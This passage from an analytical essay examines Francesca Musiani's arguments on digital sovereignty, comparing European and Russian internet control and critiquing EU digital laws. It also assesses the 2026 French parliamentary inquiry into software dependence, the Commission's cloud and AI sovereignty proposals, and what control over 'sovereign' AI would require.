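Similar methods can also have separate origins. Most of the Russian firms that sold filtering equipment started out in billing or parental control, and holding online companies responsible for what users post is common well beyond Russia. To show that one country imitated another, researchers would need drafting documents, evidence of shared suppliers, or statements from officials about where they got the idea.

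Musiani does not treat the regimes as equivalent. She, Daucé and Loveluck write that Russia fits the model of a digital dictatorship perfectly, while they describe the EU's approach as "civic regulation". They also write that "some elements" of digital authoritarianism sometimes appear in liberal democracies.

### The postcolonial critique

A different objection concerns how European sovereignty affects people outside Europe. *‘Rescuing Europe’ and ‘balancing powers’*, published in *Environment and Planning D*, argues that the EU's language of digital sovereignty revives colonial ideas. It connects today's digital projects with the infrastructure that European powers built to extract resources from their colonies, and with plans for European integration that relied on that infrastructure. Its main case is the Global Gateway, the EU's programme for funding infrastructure abroad, which the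 article says renews this colonial relationship in the Global South.

Similar language alone does not show that a cable or data centre exploits anyone; one would also want to know who owns it, who profits and whose law governs the data. But the critique does expose a gap in the constitutional argument. A Kenyan whose data passes through a European-funded system has no vote in European elections and may find it hard to use a European court. Musiani adds that European industrial policy encourages exports of surveillance technology, such as biometric identification and hacking tools, to the Global South, though she cites no source for this either.

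### Whether sovereignty fragments the internet

Critics also fear that sovereignty policies will split the internet into national pieces, creating a "splinternet". Musiani had already examined this risk in a 2022 report for the European Parliament, written with her co-authors on *L'avenir d'Internet*. "Fragmentation" can mean that networks stop exchanging traffic, or that people on the same network can reach different content and services.

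Russia has moved a long way towards the second. It has also prepared for the first, testing in December 2019 how the RuNet would work if disconnected. It cancelled further tests in 2020, officially because of the pandemic. The Telegram ban had shown how much Russian businesses relied on foreign servers. Even after the invasion, Russia's central bank kept using European security certificates.

Companies and foreign governments can also fragment the internet, along with the states that claim sovereignty. Two large American network operators, Cogent and Lumen, ended their Russian operations after the invasion of Ukraine, and Western sanctions cut off software and equipment. Some sovereignty policies don't fragment the internet. European data protection law, for example, can change what a company may do with people's information without changing the internet's shared protocols. Musiani wrote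 in 2025 that researchers still lacked systematic assessments of the consequences of sovereignty policies.

### Who can contest a blocking order

One way to test whether Europe differs from Russia and China is to look at how people can contest a blocked website. A publisher whose site a European government blocks should be able to find out who gave the order and why, challenge it in an independent court, and sometimes win. If such remedies exist but almost never change anything, the methods Europe shares with Russia and China start to matter more than the constitutional differences.

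The EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022 complicates the comparison. The member states' governments imposed it through the Council of the EU without first asking a court. RT France was able to challenge the ban in the EU's General Court, which ruled against it that July. Russian opposition media could hardly expect such a remedy at home. Measurements of EU sanctions blocking showed that ordinary users generally had no such remedy either.

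A single case can't settle the matter, so researchers would need a European equivalent of Hovyadinov's count: how many blocking orders a country issues, how many a judge approves beforehand, and how many people challenge them and win. A low success rate for challenges could mean that most orders were justified, so researchers would also have to check what the authorities had blocked and whether any of it came from critics of the government.

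The comparison also depends on what governments do when they lose in court. Russia has passed legislation to disregard judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. If a European government kept a site blocked after its own courts had ordered it restored, the claim that Europe differs in kind would be much harder to defend.

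## What the argument means for European platform, cloud and AI policy

In 2025 Musiani contrasted the EU's preference for regulation with its apparent failure to build large technology companies. Official figures support her on cloud computing, where customers rent storage, processing power and software over the internet. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the market.

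Musiani doesn't say that regulation held European firms back, and her argument doesn't imply it. The French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependencies, which finished in July 2026, blamed the dominance of the big American firms instead.

### What the EU's digital laws control

Musiani has four laws in mind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data, and lets people see, correct and sometimes delete their records. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and explain why they remove posts. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create. The Digital Markets Act stops "gatekeepers", the companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, from favouring their own products, and makes them open some services to rivals. The AI Act bans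 a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for others according to how much harm they could do.

The EU has already loosened the AI Act. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). It also bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026. The French inquiry saw the omnibus as a retreat that gave big technology companies what they wanted.

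The delay matters to people whom a high-risk system might treat unfairly, but it has little effect on who runs the technology. The Commission notes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

Other rules come closer to Musiani's concerns because they affect whether users can leave a service. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let rival messaging services connect to theirs on request. The Data Act of 2023, which Musiani's article doesn't discuss, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. The Commission points out, though, that a right to switch doesn't create European alternatives.

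### Moderation on federated networks

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. On most of these platforms, a single company decides which posts stay up, while on federated networks such as Mastodon, the people who run each server decide and can disconnect from servers whose administrators tolerate harassment.

In *Safer spaces by design?*, Ermoshina and Musiani (2025) analysed how this architecture affects moderation and what human moderators do. They started from the observation that users of secure messaging, especially in communities exposed to censorship, increasingly hesitate to trust central platforms that can filter content and block profiles. They warn of pitfalls in federation but argue that it can lead to new forms of moderation, in which communities organise themselves, share information and use technical tools against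 harassment, hate speech and disinformation.

This argument is about what federation makes possible, and it doesn't establish whether federated networks have less abuse than central ones. Cutting off a badly run server also cuts off its well-behaved users. The question now matters for public policy because the French inquiry calls for public institutions to stop communicating on social networks that don't connect with others, starting with X. Institutions that move to Mastodon would have to moderate their own servers or find someone to do it.

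### Gaia-X and DNS4EU

Musiani's 2025 article also covers criticism of two European infrastructure projects. She was reporting complaints already in circulation, not research findings.

France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 to connect cloud providers under common European rules. Critics said it had never got past the concept stage, and that it had bureaucratic procedures and gaps in its governance. Meanwhile, large European companies were turning to American partners. The French defence company Thales set up a cloud business, S3NS, with Google, and worked with Microsoft on managing encryption keys.

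Gaia-X was still active in June 2026, when it welcomed the Commission's cloud proposal and called for a "practical trusted path" to digital sovereignty, in a statement carried by Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Its continued activity doesn't show that it has achieved its aims. European providers' flat market share doesn't show that it has failed, since Gaia-X was meant to set common rules more than to sell storage. However, the Commission now proposes its own EU-wide sovereignty criteria, which suggests that buyers haven't widely adopted those of Gaia-X, since new criteria would then be harder to justify.

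The point about American partners has held up best. The electricity company EDF told the French inquiry that it uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bleu, a French company that sells Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS. With Bleu and S3NS, a French company handles daily operations, but the underlying software and its updates still come from the United States.

DNS4EU has gone further than Musiani's article suggested. She wrote in March 2025 that it had "for a time" aimed to support a European DNS resolver. In June 2025, a consortium led by the Czech security company Whalebone opened one to the public. Supporters promised better cybersecurity and smoother enforcement of content rules.

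The fear that DNS4EU concentrates too much in one place is so far mostly hypothetical, because using it is voluntary and people can choose another resolver. The fear would become more serious if governments required internet providers to use DNS4EU. Musiani's research on Russia suggests why. When hundreds of providers ran their own filters, their delays and shortcuts limited what the state could block. A single European resolver would carry out blocking orders, including mistaken ones, more reliably.

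### What the French inquiry found

The inquiry ran from February to July 2026, heard 112 people and sent ministries detailed questionnaires about their software. Philippe Latombe chaired it, and Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green deputy, was its rapporteur. The questionnaires recorded which systems public bodies use and how easily those bodies could replace them, which is close to the evidence Musiani asks for.

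The state was less dependent on American firms for its specialised software than one might expect from the debate. French suppliers provided 69% of the applications whose failure could endanger public order, public safety or lives, and 83% of those whose failure could interrupt an essential public service. The state depended most on American firms for the general-purpose software underneath: Microsoft's operating system and office tools, Oracle's databases, and VMware's software for running several virtual computers on one machine.

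These suppliers can raise prices because leaving is difficult. Some public bodies reported increases of 60% to 800% for VMware products after the American chip company Broadcom bought VMware. The inquiry estimated that French public bodies spend at least 1.5 billion euros a year on American software, about 1 billion of which could go to open-source alternatives. The 1.5 billion figure is rough because it is scaled up from purchases of 609 million euros through Ugap, a central public buyer thought to handle about 40% of the market.

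The national gendarmerie shows that moving away from proprietary software is possible. It began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s, and fewer than 2% of its workstations now have Microsoft Office. It limits spending on proprietary licences to 1 million euros a year. The change took many years and needed staff who could maintain the new systems, and many ministries lack such staff.

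Chatelain made 29 proposals and 18 recommendations. She wants all state software contracts to be open source from 2030, a public fund to maintain essential open-source components, and an immediate moratorium on data centre projects that benefit non-European companies. She also wants the state to hold "golden shares" in the AI companies Mistral and ChapsVision. Such shares usually give their holder a veto over major decisions.

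### Buying European, sharing software or choosing dependencies

EuroStack, an association of European technology companies, thinks Europe should start with its spending. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra told the inquiry that Europe had regulated a great deal but had not built enough. She wants governments to buy some of what they need from European firms, although private customers account for 80% of demand.

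Her colleague Yann Lechelle, who runs the software company Probabl, cited an estimate that Europe pays foreign technology suppliers 260 billion euros a year. He said redirecting 1% to 3% of this to European suppliers would double or triple their revenue. He argued that good European products already exist but come from many small firms, whereas American companies sell complete packages. Lechelle and EuroStack's other members would benefit from this policy, but their diagnosis could still be right.

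Bernard Benhamou, secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, puts more emphasis on the size of European companies. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2026), he argued that companies will evade any regulation unless it is backed by an industrial policy and strong European firms. He called for a "Buy European Act" and for mergers that would create European giants subject to European law. He also accused the French state of "schizophrenia" for talking about sovereignty while giving its health data platform to Microsoft and buying intelligence software from the American company Palantir.

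Chatelain asked Benhamou whether American companies operating in Europe were not already subject to European law, which would make enforcement the problem. Another deputy, Nicolas Bonnet, doubted that copying the American giants would solve everything and preferred models based on open software. The inquiry's conclusions tend towards the same view and quote Henri Verdier, a former head of the state's digital department, as saying that "it is not enough to change the tyrant's nationality".

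France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs wants the state, companies and digital commons to work together, and treats organising this cooperation as urgent (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, 2026, *De l'urgence d'organiser la coopération*). Digital commons are shared resources, such as open-source programs, that a community maintains and anyone can use. An executive from Orange and the head of the national mapping agency were among those who led the work. The hard part is paying for maintenance. Germany has a 25-million-euro fund for basic software that everyone uses but few people can make money from. France is investing in shared tools with Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

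Others doubt that Europe can replace most of what it imports. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) welcomes protection for critical technology but suggests that the gap in AI may be too wide to close. This supports Nocetti's view that Europe should choose its dependencies. Even Caffarra told the inquiry that Europe could not break completely with American suppliers, so the practical disagreement is about what to replace first and who should supply the replacements.

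Musiani's argument can help assess each policy, though it doesn't establish which is best. Buying European technology changes who gets the money and often whose law applies, but a closed French product could be as hard for a ministry to leave as Threema. Lechelle suggested requiring open-source technology in public tenders, which would make it easier to change suppliers later. The two policies work better together, provided the state also keeps people who understand the code.

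### The Commission's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which contains two proposed laws, one on chips and the other on cloud and AI, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology and AI in energy. The largest sum it calls for is an extra 200 billion euros for data centres by 2036. Chips would get 120 billion, very large computing centres, AI and cloud services together 100 billion, and open source 2 billion over seven years. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), these are mostly targets for mobilising money, with public funds meant to attract private investors.

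The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Who uses the new data centres will determine whether this reduces dependence. In France, developers have reserved almost 15 gigawatts of grid capacity for data centres, equal to 24% of the country's nuclear capacity. The inquiry found that specialised French or European operators held only 9% of the reserved capacity.

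The Act would also create four levels of sovereignty for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Governments would assess the risks and decide which services need a higher level. At level 1, the minimum, providers would have to store and process data in the EU, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could presumably meet that requirement, although American law could still oblige it to hand over the data.

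In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than change it. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, because the higher levels apply only where a service helps preserve "public order". Level 2 would still allow "sovereign" services involving American tech giants. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later make exceptions for particular countries.

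A French case shows how much such a threshold can matter. The education ministry chose the American company Salesforce for a system that handles staff recruitment, training and appraisal. France's data protection and cybersecurity agencies both gave negative opinions on the system's protection against foreign laws, and Salesforce acknowledged that foreign authorities could ask it for customers' data. The ministry accepted that the data were sensitive but went ahead, partly because it thought a breach was unlikely to threaten public order. Other administrations could reason the same way under the EU proposal.

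Technology companies object that the Act goes too far. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of the CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American firms. The CCIA's worry about a divided market is separate from the fear of a "splinternet".

The Act is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, listed it as legislation in progress. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were arguing that month that the Act should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its industry grow. Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the sovereignty levels.

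### Applying the argument to "sovereign" AI

Musiani seems to have published little on AI regulation. Her 2025 article lists the AI Act among the EU's digital laws and mentions AI as one of the technologies that people now connect with sovereignty, but analyses neither. Her "Governance by algorithms" (2013) was about search results and shopping recommendations. Applying her approach to AI therefore goes beyond what she has argued.

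"Sovereign AI" is as vague as digital sovereignty. The American chip company Nvidia, which helped to popularise the term, defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In the dialogue by Couture and colleagues, Toupin notes that the Canadian telecoms company Telus announced two "sovereign AI factories" with Nvidia. She asks how an American partner affects Canadian sovereignty, and whether the label still fits if workers in other countries prepare the training data.

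In a more promising case, the French state's digital department has built an AI assistant for public servants using models from Mistral, a French company. The assistant runs on cloud services certified by ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency that Musiani advises. A researcher following her approach would ask who controls the chips, the cloud, the model and its updates.

Nvidia and other foreign companies design most of the chips that run large AI models. Lechelle thinks Europe would need ten to twenty years to catch up in making semiconductors. He considers this dependence less urgent than others because a buyer owns its chips but only rents cloud services. That is a fair point about machines already installed, but owning them helps less when a ministry needs more and the supplier or its government refuses to sell. The Commission's proposal leaves hardware out of its sovereignty assessment, which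 Warso and Irion consider a mistake.

Control of the cloud matters every day because the operator can interrupt the service and may be able to see what users type. The French certification is meant to protect against foreign laws as well as hackers. But, as with official messaging, it does not stop the French administration from keeping records of what staff ask.

An AI model's "weights" are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. An administration with its own copy of the weights and the right to use them can keep running the model even if the developer closes, but if it can only use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*, the deputy chairing Mistral's hearing before the inquiry described its model as open source. But the inquiry warned that many models carry that label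 without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires developers to describe their training data fully.

Updates are the hardest part to control. AI improves so quickly that an administration keeping its old model may soon have a much worse tool, but a new version can answer the same question differently. The state would need staff who can test each version and refuse it if necessary. A golden share in Mistral might prevent a foreign takeover, but it wouldn't provide those staff or pay for the next model.

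In a survey of 1,867 public servants in early 2026, 85% said they used AI tools provided by their employer, but 55% also used chatbots informally, which may send sensitive information to companies the state never chose. A ministry could block those chatbots on its network, but staff could still use them on their phones. It would probably work better to make the official assistant good enough that staff don't want to use the others.
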